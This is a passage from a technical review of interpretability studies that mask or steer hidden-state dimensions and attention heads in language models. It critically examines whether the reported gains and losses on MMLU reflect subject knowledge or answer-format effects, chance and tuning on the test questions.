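| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

Further down, the separation is less clear. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about ten. The actual overlap was 28, so some heads have at least a modest role in both.

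In one check, Opiełka and colleagues removed the letters and had Llama 3.1 70B answer with the right word from the list. The function vectors for these prompts still grouped by format, so the letter itself doesn't explain why the vectors differ between formats. Choosing from a list may be enough to change how the model carries out the task.

Another check copied head outputs between formats, for example from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended ones. The heads with the largest effects again included those that make up the function vector and none of those that make up the concept vector. The largest average effect was 0.23 from multiple choice to open-ended English, but only 0.02 in the opposite direction. So although the function vectors are nearly orthogonal, the heads that make them up carry some information that works in another format.

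The similarity scores are somewhat biased in favour of the concept vectors. The researchers chose the heads because their outputs grouped these prompts by relation, so it isn't surprising that the sums of those outputs do too. The relations also involve different kinds of words, such as verbs for past tenses and nouns for plurals, so a head's outputs could differ between relations without representing the relations themselves. Testing the vectors on new prompts provides more independent evidence.

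### What the vectors add to "salty"

For this test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed two tasks. Each prompt had three examples of one relation, such as opposites, and two of translation from English into French, followed by a new word. When the word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added a vector for opposites to the last token's hidden state. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, with the increases in percentage points.

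| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The opening bracket comes from the multiple-choice examples, where every answer has the form "(d)". The function vector from those prompts made the model begin a multiple-choice answer even though the new prompt had no options, while the concept vector from the same prompts made the model more likely to give the opposite of "salty".

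This example covers one word in one model, but the results across the four models follow the same pattern. Concept vectors from different formats had more similar effects on the next token than function vectors did. Function vectors usually had larger effects when their format matched that of the new prompt.

Concept vectors were also ineffective when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen a task that is already present rather than start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation while the function heads carry it out, or that the concept heads might be a backup. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

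### From word relations to school subjects

If school subjects work similarly, the parts of a model that drive its exam answers need not be the parts that represent biology. But "opposite" is an instruction for what to do with a word, whereas biology is the topic of a text. In MMLU, the instruction is the same in every subject, so the heads that carry it out might contain little information about the subject.

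Some concepts may also lack a representation that is stable across formats. In an earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers found consistent vectors for opposites and categories but not for "previous" and "next". Prompts for these two concepts clustered by the type of list or by whether they used words or letters. Whether a model has a stable representation of biology therefore needs to be tested.

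RSA could be part of that test, with the same subjects in multiple-choice and prose form, but it would need a change for single dimensions because the cosine similarity of two single numbers is always 1 or −1, depending only on their signs. Researchers could instead check whether a dimension's values on two prompts are closer when the prompts share a subject. Dimension 2106 of Gemma-2-2B might pass such a test and still have little effect on exam scores, just as the concept heads had little effect in activation patching.

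## What does switching off a dimension show about subject knowledge?

If a model needs a dimension to answer biology questions, removing that dimension should lower its biology scores. Roh and colleagues tested this by masking one dimension at a time. They set it to zero at every layer but left the input embeddings unchanged, then measured accuracy on 50 questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects. Testing every dimension took over 6.5 million answers for Gemma-2-2B alone, so a way to find important dimensions with less computation would be useful.

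### How much damage one dimension can do

The researchers ranked each subject's dimensions in two ways. The first ranking is by damage, meaning how much accuracy fell when the dimension was masked, with the largest fall first. The second is by importance score, which reflects how large a dimension's values are on the subject's prompts. The table gives the average accuracy loss across all subjects, in percentage points.

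| Rank | Gemma-2-2B, by damage | Gemma-2-2B, by importance score | Qwen3-8B, by damage | Qwen3-8B, by importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 51.3 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 34.6 | 49.9 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Masking the most damaging dimension reduced Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 73.3% to 22.0%. In Qwen3-8B, masking the two dimensions with the highest importance scores did almost as much damage as masking the two most damaging dimensions in each subject, so they must usually be the same ones. Masking Qwen3-8B's lower-ranked dimensions made little difference.

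### Why the worst case overstates the effect

The ranking by damage uses the same 50 questions to choose the worst dimension and to measure its effect. Each question is worth 2 percentage points, and some dimensions will look important only because masking them happened to change a few borderline answers from right to wrong.

Suppose masking a dimension did no real damage and only changed borderline answers, turning an average of 0.5 right answers wrong and 0.5 wrong answers right. If these changes were independent, masking the worst of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would usually lower the score by about four questions, or 8 points. On new questions, masking that same dimension would not lower the score on average. Averaging over 57 subjects doesn't remove this bias, because each subject's figure is already the lowest of 2,304.

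The actual effect of chance seems to be smaller than in this example. In Roh and colleagues' full ranking, average accuracy fell by at least 2 points at 180 ranks, including 12 where it fell by at least 4. At the other end of the ranking, it rose by at least 2 points at 38 ranks. Masking is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge at so many ranks, so these gains give a rough estimate of how many changes of this size arise by chance, and they are too few for chance to explain all the losses.

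The 11.4-point loss is a fairer estimate for Gemma-2-2B, because the researchers chose the dimension using importance scores from a separate set of 50 prompts per subject, not the evaluation results. The remaining 3.2 points of the 14.6-point loss may not all be due to chance, since the dimension with the largest values may not be the one a subject depends on most. Researchers could separate the two explanations by finding the dimension that causes the largest loss when switched off on half of the questions, then measuring its effect on the other half.

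### What the 89% recall means

For a given subject, the 100 dimensions with the highest importance scores included, on average, 89.4% of the ten or so dimensions that did the most damage when switched off. They included 94.9% of the top five and 78.9% of the top 20. A random set of 100 would include only 4.3%, so the score is a good guide to which dimensions Gemma-2-2B relies on most.

Masking sets a dimension to zero, which changes it by its own value. On a typical token, that change is around 100 for dimension 334 and around 1 for an average dimension. The importance score measures roughly how large the change will be, so a high recall partly reflects that larger changes do more damage.

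The recall also doesn't show whether the dimensions are specific to a subject. If the same few dimensions were essential in all 57 subjects and always had large values, the recall would be just as high. A simple check would be to measure what share of the dimensions that do the most damage in biology when switched off are among the 100 with the highest scores for mathematics. If that share were also close to 89%, the method would be finding dimensions that the model needs for everything.

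### Lost knowledge or a missing letter?

A score of 22% on four-option questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, could result from answers in the wrong format as well as from lost knowledge. In their steering experiments, Roh and colleagues score answers by exact match. The output must be the right letter and nothing else, so a model that replied with the text of the right option would get no credit. The masking experiments presumably use the same scoring, because the unmasked accuracies are the same in both sets of experiments.

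The score is therefore a product of two quantities:

accuracy = share of answers that are valid letters × accuracy among those answers

Very different kinds of damage can give the same result, as these invented cases show.

| Effect of masking | Valid letters | Correct among valid letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses | 100% | 22% | 22% |
| Both abilities suffer | 60% | 37% | 22% |
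| The model often fails to give a letter | 30% | 73% | 22% |

In the last case, the model is as accurate as the undamaged Qwen3-8B whenever it gives a letter. The actual score of 22.0% is about 3.7 standard errors below 25%, which suggests that some answers were not valid letters. Choosing the worst dimension could also explain part of the gap. Gemma-2-2B's 42.0% is ambiguous in the same way.

This problem does occur in other damaged models. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) removed about 5% of the neurons in the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Their method had marked these neurons as important for all eight of their benchmarks. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.3% to 5.1%. Picking one of the four letters at random for each question would have scored about 25%, so most of the answers can't have been ordinary guesses.

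Even undamaged models can fail to follow the answer format. On CMMLU, a set of Chinese multiple-choice questions, 23.6% of Qwen1.5-MoE's answers copied the text of an option instead of giving a letter. After He and colleagues removed the half of the neurons in its experts that seemed least important, that share fell to 5.9% and accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.9%. Removing neurons is unlikely to have taught the model any facts, so better compliance with the format is a more plausible reason for the gain.

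Researchers who mask dimensions should therefore publish the share of answers that are valid letters. They could also take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest score as the model's answer, even if the model would have produced something else. Masking might still make the model choose the same letter every time, which researchers could detect by rotating the options among the letters.

### Setting a dimension to its mean instead of zero

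Dimension 334 ranks first in biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science. Masking it removes both its constant value on the opening marker and any information it carries about the subject.

Losing this constant also affects the rescaling before each block, which divides a token's hidden state by its length. On the opening marker, that length comes mostly from dimensions 334 and 535, with values of about 2,044 and 932. If the remaining values are small, masking dimension 334 would cut the length by more than half. The marker's other values would then enter the next block at more than twice their usual size, and this effect would be the same in biology and law.

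In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) measured how much models depend on such constants. They set the massive activations either to zero or to their average value at the layer where the activations first appeared. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

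| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |

Gemma-2-2B became much worse at predicting ordinary text when these values were set to zero, but was unaffected when they were set to their mean. Sun and colleagues had found the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B's benchmark scores. Much of the 11.4-point loss in Gemma-2-2B could therefore come from removing a constant that the model needs in every subject. Gemma-2-9B would be better for testing subject knowledge, since it hardly depends on the constant.

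Qwen3-8B may be fragile in a similar way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studied the smaller Qwen3-4B and masked some dimensions of the hidden state of the token with massive activations. Performance on general benchmarks fell substantially whether it masked random dimensions or the largest ones.

Setting a dimension to its mean can also lower accuracy. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that mix standard attention with a variant that needs less compute. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy on an easy science test was 49.4% with the four largest coordinates set to zero, 62.0% with them set to their mean, and 72.3% with four random coordinates set to zero. The mean restored only part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the exact values matter in this model. A biology score that still fell after a dimension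 was set to its mean would be better evidence that the model uses the dimension's variation.

The choice of mean affects the result. In a 100-token prompt, dimension 334 might be at 2,044 on the opening marker and around 100 elsewhere, with an overall mean of about 119. Using that mean everywhere would still remove almost all of the constant from the marker, so Owen and colleagues calculated separate means for the first token and later tokens. The mean should also cover several subjects. If a dimension were always at 20 in biology and 10 in mathematics, replacing it with the biology mean would leave the biology signal intact, but replacing it with the common mean of 15 would remove the signal.

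### The control with another subject's dimensions

To test whether the damage is specific to the subject, Roh and colleagues also compared masking a subject's own dimension with masking the dimension of the same rank for another, randomly chosen subject. These are the average losses in Gemma-2-2B, in percentage points.

| Rank | Subject's own dimension | Other subject's dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.23 | 1.86 |
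| 5 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.21 |

Masking the subject's own dimension did more damage at every rank. At the top of the table, the 3.4-point difference is about 96 of the 2,850 questions, more than chance would easily produce. This is evidence that masking dimensions near the top of different subjects' lists does unequal damage.

One of the rank labels is probably wrong, however. The 5.23-point loss, with an accuracy of 51.30%, appears here at rank 3 but at rank 2 in the researchers' main results for the importance score.

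Whichever label is right, the published rankings make the result hard to interpret. High school biology and high school mathematics have the same first four dimensions, in the same order. If the control for biology at rank 2 or 3 came from mathematics, the researchers would have masked the same dimension twice, and the difference would have been exactly zero. If half of all pairs overlapped this way, the other half would need an average difference of 6.7 points to produce the reported 3.4.

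Roh and colleagues might have avoided this overlap by choosing control dimensions that did not rank high in the subject they were testing, but they don't describe such a rule. The rule would also weaken the control, because a dimension that ranks high in law but not in biology has smaller values on biology prompts, so setting it to zero changes less. A fair control would need dimensions whose values are similar in size to those of the tested dimensions on the same prompts. Random dimensions are too weak to serve as this control. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed random dimensions in the last layer of eight models, accuracy at predicting the next word never changed by more than 0.1%.

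The control also leaves out the top rank, where the loss is 11.4 points. Dimension 334 has that rank in at least four subjects, so comparing any two of them would show no difference. There is therefore no evidence that the largest masking effect in Gemma-2-2B is specific to a subject.

Even without these problems, the control would be incomplete, because it only compares the effects of switching off different dimensions on the same subject. To find out whether a biology dimension is specific to biology, researchers also need to switch it off and measure the damage in other subjects.

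### When damage to mathematics is really damage to writing

Comparing subjects can be misleading if their tests require different kinds of answers. In another experiment, He and colleagues zeroed 12 of the roughly 1.35 million neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE's experts. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 0.8% on the GSM8K word problems, but only from 59.3% to 53.4% on MMLU. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the neurons held the model's mathematical ability.

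The researchers then read all 1,319 answers to the word problems. The share with real reasoning had dropped from 60.0% to 4.2%. In 31% of cases, the model repeated the question, often cut short or with the names changed, and in 7.5% it produced nothing. All ten correct answers were coincidences, such as a number copied from the question that happened to match the correct answer.

Masking these neurons also reduced attention to the opening token by about 70% in the middle layers. He and colleagues suggest that the model needs this attention to stay stable over a long answer, but not to produce a single letter. This explanation remains tentative because they didn't mask other neurons with equally large activations. The model's outputs nonetheless show that it had lost much more than mathematics. Its accuracy on MMLU's mathematics subjects would help show whether it could still answer mathematical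 questions with a letter.

### The test that would settle it

In neuropsychology, a "double dissociation" is a pair of cases in which one injury impairs ability X but spares Y, while another impairs Y but spares X. Showing the equivalent in a language model requires at least two dimensions and two subject areas. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
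| No masking | 70% | 60% |
| Dimension A masked | 50% | 59% |
| Dimension B masked | 69% | 42% |

Masking A lowers the biology score by 20 points and the mathematics score by 1, while masking B lowers biology by 1 and mathematics by 18. The result for A alone would be weaker evidence, because masking A might disturb the model generally, and biology answers might be more sensitive to that disturbance. For example, if the model had started at 28% in mathematics, its score could hardly have fallen before reaching the level of guessing. The result for B shows that mathematics scores can fall while biology scores barely change, so a difference in sensitivity can't explain both results.

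Format could still explain both results if the biology options are sentences and the mathematics options are numbers. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment with free-form answers, count how often the model gives a valid option letter, and set each dimension to its mean instead of zero. If setting dimension A to zero lowers multiple-choice scores in biology, these checks would help show why.

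| What dimension A provides | Mathematics, multiple choice | Valid letters | Biology, free answers | Biology, A set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of biology | Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | Worse |
| Help with producing a letter | Worse | Fewer | Unchanged | Worse or unchanged |
| A constant the model relies on | Worse | Possibly fewer | Worse | Unchanged |

Several studies have run parts of this test on sets of neurons. Han and colleagues measured how much disabling one domain's neurons hurt other domains. They also found that, in all four of their domains, disabling the domain's own neurons hurt its tasks much more than disabling other domains' neurons did. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes a full table for Llama-3.1-8B, with one culture's neurons zeroed in each row and one culture's texts in each column. Perplexity rose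 mainly where the cultures matched, and zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. Perplexity is useful here because it doesn't require the model to answer in letters.

Neurons shared across tasks can hide task-specific effects. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) compares seven tasks. In some models, including Gemma-3-12B, suppressing the neurons most important for one task lowered accuracy on that task alone. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this happened only after the researchers excluded neurons that were important for all seven tasks. A similar step for Gemma-2-2B would remove dimensions such as 334 and 1068 from every subject's list before masking.

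Zhou and colleagues also varied the format, selecting separate sets of neurons for multiple-choice and free-text mathematics. Zeroing either set reduced accuracy on GSM8K to about 1% or less in all six models, while removing the same number of unimportant neurons lowered it by less than five points. So the neurons chosen with multiple-choice questions were also necessary for written answers. But each set included neurons shared with other domains, so the drop on GSM8K alone doesn't show that the damage was confined to mathematics.

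Masking a single dimension will probably have a much smaller effect than masking a set of neurons. Dimension 2106, the best candidate for a biology dimension, ranks seventh in biology, and masking dimensions around that rank lowered scores by about 3.4 points on average, which is fewer than two answers on a 50-question test. If masking changed whether 10% of the answers were correct, researchers would need about 770 questions for a 3.4-point loss to be three standard errors from zero, so they would have to pool several biology exams.

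Even if masking dimension 2106 had no effect on 770 questions, the dimension could still carry information about biology. When many dimensions hold the same information, the model can lose one and still answer correctly. To test whether the model depends on the biology dimensions together, researchers could mask progressively larger groups of them and compare the effects with those of masking groups of equal size and magnitude that don't respond to biology.

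## Does steering subject dimensions improve subject knowledge?

Masking a dimension shows what a model loses without it. Roh and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers to exam questions through steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state as the model answers. Steering raised exam scores, and raised them more when the researchers changed only a subject's highest-ranked dimensions, a variant they call critical dimension steering. However, they had more chances to find a good setting for this variant, and a higher exam score doesn't always reflect better knowledge.

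### Building the steering vector

For each subject, the researchers took the 50 questions they had used to rank the dimensions and separated those the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. At each layer, they averaged the hidden state over the tokens of each prompt and then over the prompts in each group. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average over correct prompts − average over incorrect prompts

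Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state h:

new h = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength. The restricted version first multiplies the vector by a mask m, a list that contains 1 for the k dimensions with the highest importance scores and 0 for all the others:

new h = h + α · (m ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position. Suppose a hidden state has three dimensions with values (100, 2, −20), the vector is (4, 0.5, −3) and α is 0.5. Ordinary steering gives (102, 2.25, −21.5). If the mask keeps only the first and third dimensions of the vector, the result is (102, 2, −21.5).

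The vector compares questions the model answered correctly with different questions it answered incorrectly, so it can pick up any difference between easy and hard questions, including their length. In Gemma-2-2B, the opening marker adds 20.4 to dimension 334's average in a 100-token prompt and 17.0 in a 120-token prompt. If the correctly answered prompts had 100 tokens and the incorrectly answered ones had 120, length alone would create a difference of 3.4 in dimension 334, unless the researchers left the marker out of the average.

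Some of the averages also cover very few prompts. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the evaluation questions on high school government and politics correctly, so its average for incorrect prompts would come from about three questions.

The mask also doesn't isolate subject content. For biology, it includes dimension 2106, the best candidate for a biology dimension, but also dimensions 1645 and 1824, which vary mostly with the exam format. A higher biology score could come from changing any of the three.

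### The reported gains

On Gemma-2-2B, restricted steering raised average accuracy across the 57 subjects by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 1.51 for steering all dimensions. Restricted steering did better than steering all dimensions in 34 subjects, worse in 5, and the same in 18.

In high school biology, restricted steering gained 6 points, or three answers, and full steering gained nothing. In clinical knowledge, restricted steering gained 12 points and full steering gained 6. Roh and colleagues also report larger gains in science subjects, where they say precise recall is crucial, but they had moved six medical subjects into that group.

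They found the same ordering in four other models.

| Model | Unsteered accuracy | All dimensions | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | +1.51 | +3.09 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 38.8% | +2.70 | +4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6% | +1.56 | +3.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% | +1.47 | +2.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.6% | −0.14 | +1.40 |

The pattern is less consistent within a subject. In high school biology, restricted steering did better in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, worse in OLMo-2-1B and Qwen3-8B, and equally well in Gemma-2-9B.

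One of the largest gains shows why a higher score may not mean more knowledge. Restricted steering raised OLMo-2-1B's score in high school chemistry from 14% to 28%, but guessing alone should score about 25%. The scoring required an exact match, so the model may have improved only by producing valid letters more often. The low starting score could also be bad luck, since the test had only 50 questions.

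### Fifty settings against ten

Roh and colleagues tuned the steering separately for each subject. They tried ten strengths, from 0.1 to 1.0, and for the restricted version they also tried five mask sizes, from 100 to 500 dimensions. This gave 50 settings for the restricted version and 10 for the full version. They report the best accuracy each method achieved. They describe no separate questions for tuning, so they apparently chose the best setting on the same 50 questions used for the final score.

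Choosing this way favours the method with more settings, even if no setting helps. Suppose steering has no real effect, but each setting's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. This is roughly what would happen if each setting changed two borderline answers, each equally likely to gain or lose a mark. If the settings were independent, the best of 50 would gain 6.7 points on average, and the best of 10 would gain 4.6. The method with 50 settings would appear 2.1 points better, which is more than the 1.58-point advantage in Gemma-2-2B.

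Real settings are correlated. A strength of 0.5 will produce nearly the same answers as a strength of 0.6, so 6.7 and 4.6 are each upper bounds for noise of this size, and the gap between them could be smaller or larger than 2.1 points. If all ten strengths gave the same answers but the five mask sizes were independent, the comparison would be between the best of five scores and a single score, and the gap would average about 3.5 points. On formal logic, even the best of the ten strengths for full steering scored 8 points below the unsteered model, while restricted steering matched it. Some of the harm from full steering therefore seems real rather than random variation, and restricting the vector may well prevent it.

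The number of wins is no more conclusive than the average. Excluding ties, the restricted method won in 34 of 39 subjects (87%). If all 60 settings were equally good and independent, the best one would still belong to the restricted method five times out of six (83%).

A fairer comparison uses the same mask size for every subject, which leaves both methods with ten strengths.

| Mask size | Average gain | Subjects better / worse / tied against full steering |
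|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| 200 | 1.61 | 23 / 17 / 17 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 19 / 12 / 26 |
| 400 | 1.86 | 18 / 14 / 25 |
| 500 | 2.07 | 21 / 11 / 25 |
| All 2,304 | 1.51 | |

The advantage shrinks from 1.58 points to at most 0.56, or about 16 of the 2,850 questions. If one method was right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 0.6 points. With 100 dimensions, the number Roh and colleagues use to define a subject's critical dimensions, the restricted method gained slightly less than full steering.

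The researchers conclude that choosing the mask size for each subject "remains essential for optimal control". Subjects may need different sizes, but fixing the size would produce the same drop if the chosen sizes had done best only by chance. Testing on new questions could distinguish these explanations, because a size should keep its advantage there only if it suits the subject.

Both methods also picked their strength on the evaluation questions, so even the fixed-size gains over the unsteered model are probably too high.

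### When steering mends the answer format

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026), presented at ICML, avoids most of this selection problem by using separate training, validation and test data. The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features instead of single dimensions. On 4,000 training questions, they calculated how each feature's activation while the model produced its answer correlated with whether the answer was correct. In the main version, they took the most strongly correlated feature from each of 25 layers and added its direction to the hidden state, scaled by the feature's average activation on correct answers.

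Averaged over five runs, accuracy on MMLU rose from 52.2% to 55.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without answer options, it went from 3.78% to 3.74%. Cho and colleagues take the SimpleQA result as a sign that the method amplifies existing behaviour and doesn't add knowledge. Such a low score left plenty of room for improvement if the method had helped the model recall facts.

Many of the features Cho and colleagues selected for MMLU have little to do with any subject. According to the features' automated descriptions, the one with the strongest correlation responds to input fields and assigned values in forms, and others respond to structured data, options in forms, colons or code. They explain in an appendix that Gemma-2-2B tends to give answers other than A, B, C or D, and that steering largely fixes this.

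Features chosen on one multiple-choice test can also raise accuracy on another. On MMLU-Pro, features chosen on MMLU raised accuracy from 14.0% to 19.7%, more than the 17.6% reached with features chosen on MMLU-Pro itself. Features from one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 54.7%. The researchers suggest that these features encode general question-answering ability. The tests' shared answer format is a simpler explanation, although it doesn't fit every result, since features from another part of BBQ lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

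Constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only among the listed option letters, provides a more direct test. On MMLU-Pro, it raised the unsteered model's accuracy from 14.0% to 30.3% in one run. Steering then added only 0.7 points, about a fifth of the 3.6 points it added when the model could produce any token.

On MMLU, restricting the unsteered model's answers to A, B, C and D brought it to about the same accuracy as several kinds of training and steering.

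| Method on Gemma-2-2B | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered, any token allowed | 52.2% |
| Unsteered, only A–D allowed | 55.4% |
| *CorrSteer*, one feature per layer | 55.5% |
| Steering by a difference of means | 55.1% |
| Features chosen by mutual information | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the same 4,000 questions | 55.8% |

Averaged over five runs, steering scores only 0.1 points higher than the unsteered model restricted to A–D. Cho and colleagues argue that their gain goes beyond format because steering reached 56.3% in the run where they tested the restriction, but that run was better than average.

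They also tested whether "format compliance rather than knowledge" explains the gain. They dropped all features related to structure, punctuation or code and steered with the remaining 14, which had descriptions such as medicine, mathematics or chemistry. Accuracy was 55.1%, so these features retained 89% of the gain.

This shows that steering can raise the score without features that have format-related descriptions, but the gain may not come from knowledge. An automated description summarises the text on which a feature is active, and adding the feature's direction just before an answer can have other effects, such as making a letter more likely. The method also adds the same features to every question, and a chemistry feature is unlikely to supply facts about law. The steered model's 55.1% is still slightly below what the unsteered model scored when it had to choose a letter. Repeating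 the steering test with constrained decoding would show how much of the gain remains.

As a control, steering with random features reduced accuracy to 6.3%, or 28.7% with constrained decoding. The choice of features clearly matters, but a control that damages the model this badly can't show whether the selected features improve its knowledge or its answer format.

The 0.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro under constrained decoding is the best evidence that steering does more than help the model produce valid answer letters. The gain could still come from weakening the model's preference for certain letters, which rotating the options would reveal.

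### Steering with professions

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, restricted all answers to A–D from the start, so invalid letters can't explain their results. They tried to steer models towards 29 roles, most of them professions, such as biologist, nurse and lawyer. To build each vector, they subtracted the average hidden state on 128 general requests from the average on 128 requests that someone in that role might make, so the vectors didn't come from exam questions. They used MMLU questions in the matching subject to choose the best layer and token position for each role, and set aside 30% of the questions for testing.

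The reported gains are relative to the original score, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. Some results for Gemma-2-9B match the vectors' roles. For example, the biologist vector produced the largest gain in natural science. But many vectors helped most in a subject unrelated to their role.

| Role added | Mathematics | Medicine | Natural science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | +9.5% | +4.2% | +2.2% |
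| Nurse | +16.7% | +2.4% | +6.7% |
| Biologist | +10.7% | +3.6% | +11.2% |
| Economic researcher | +10.7% | +4.7% | +9.0% |

The nurse vector raised accuracy more than the mathematician vector did in mathematics, but less in medicine. The model started at 29% accuracy in mathematics, not far above guessing, so a 16.7% relative gain is only about 5 percentage points.

The published accuracy changes may also include questions used to choose the vectors. Of the 287 mathematics questions, 200 were used to choose the vectors and 87 were for testing. With a starting accuracy of 29%, one extra correct answer on the 87 test questions would be a relative gain of about 4%, but the results include gains of 1.2%, 2.4% and 3.6%. These match one, two and three extra correct answers out of all 287 questions.

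Potertì and colleagues also removed each role's direction from the hidden state. Removing the politician direction raised mathematics accuracy by 46%, from 29% to about 43%, a larger gain than adding any role's direction produced. Removing a direction can't give the model new mathematical facts, so the model must already have been able to answer these questions, and something in its usual processing, perhaps a preference for certain answer letters, was lowering its score. Adding a vector could raise a score for the same reason.

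To check what the role directions represented, the researchers added each one at triple strength while asking the model what the symbol ♦ meant. Another language model judged whether the reply related to the role. Among the directions that improved performance in the role's subject, only 6% to 30%, depending on the model, produced a reply judged to be related. The check is imperfect, since a direction could help with medical questions without making a symbol seem medical.

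The most favourable result is on MedQA, a separate medical exam, where vectors for five medical roles raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 52% to between 53.6% and 55.0%. The researchers had chosen these vectors on MMLU, so tuning on the test questions can't explain the gain. However, the MMLU results suggest that many role vectors help with multiple-choice questions in general. Testing the mathematician and lawyer vectors on MedQA would show whether the gain is specific to medical roles.

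### Steering compared with asking

Asking a model to act as a biologist or reply with exactly one letter can be a simpler alternative to changing its hidden states. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models had to follow an ordinary instruction while including a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The researchers combined these ratings into a score that is low if any one of them is low.

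Prompting scored 0.894 on average, while steering with a difference of means scored 0.239. The same difference of means was much better at detecting whether a text contained the concept, with an AUC of 0.942. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well, but steering with their directions scored only 0.098. A direction can therefore reliably detect a biology text and still be a poor way to change what the model writes.

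Wu and colleagues measured whether responses mentioned a concept, not whether the model knew more about it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) comes closer to testing knowledge. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting (90.8 vs. 87.9). When the model portrayed public figures such as Marie Curie, which requires biographical facts, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The paper suggests that steering struggles to bring in knowledge not already active in the context. Neither study rules out small gains on exam questions, but both show why a steering experiment should include a well-written prompt as a baseline.

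### Controls for a claim of better knowledge

A higher biology score has several possible explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any change of this size helps | A random mask, with the added vector scaled to the same length |
| The change helps in every subject | Another subject's mask and another subject's vector |
| The model gives more valid letters | Constrained decoding with and without steering |
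| The model's preference for certain letters changes | The same options under different letters |
| Only exam performance improves | Questions with free answers |
| The best setting was lucky | Separate questions for tuning and testing |
| An instruction would work as well | A prompt with the same aim |

Roh and colleagues did not test a random mask on MMLU. Because most dimensions have small values, a random mask would probably need a stronger vector to change the hidden state as much as a subject mask does. To test another subject's mask, researchers could apply the biology vector only to the dimensions that rank highest in law. They would also need to compare the dimensions that appear in only one of the two masks, because the masks overlap. If the law mask raised biology scores just as much, the gain would not depend on biology dimensions.

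Reassigning the answer letters can change the effect of steering, even when every answer is valid. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from prompts about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. In the original prompts, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original letters, steering moved the score towards the intended answer by 4.63 units. When A meant normal, B expected and C taboo, steering still favoured the original letters by 3.07 units and moved the score away from the intended meaning by 0.97. In a test of moral judgements, however, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

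Tests of steering need free-answer questions because gains on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to them. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, steered models with language vectors to improve their knowledge of local cultures. Average gains stayed below half a percentage point, and gains on multiple-choice questions didn't predict gains on short-answer questions. The language vectors had larger effects than random vectors, whose effects were close to zero, but they lowered some scores and raised others. A larger effect than a random vector's is therefore not enough to show that a vector is reliably useful.

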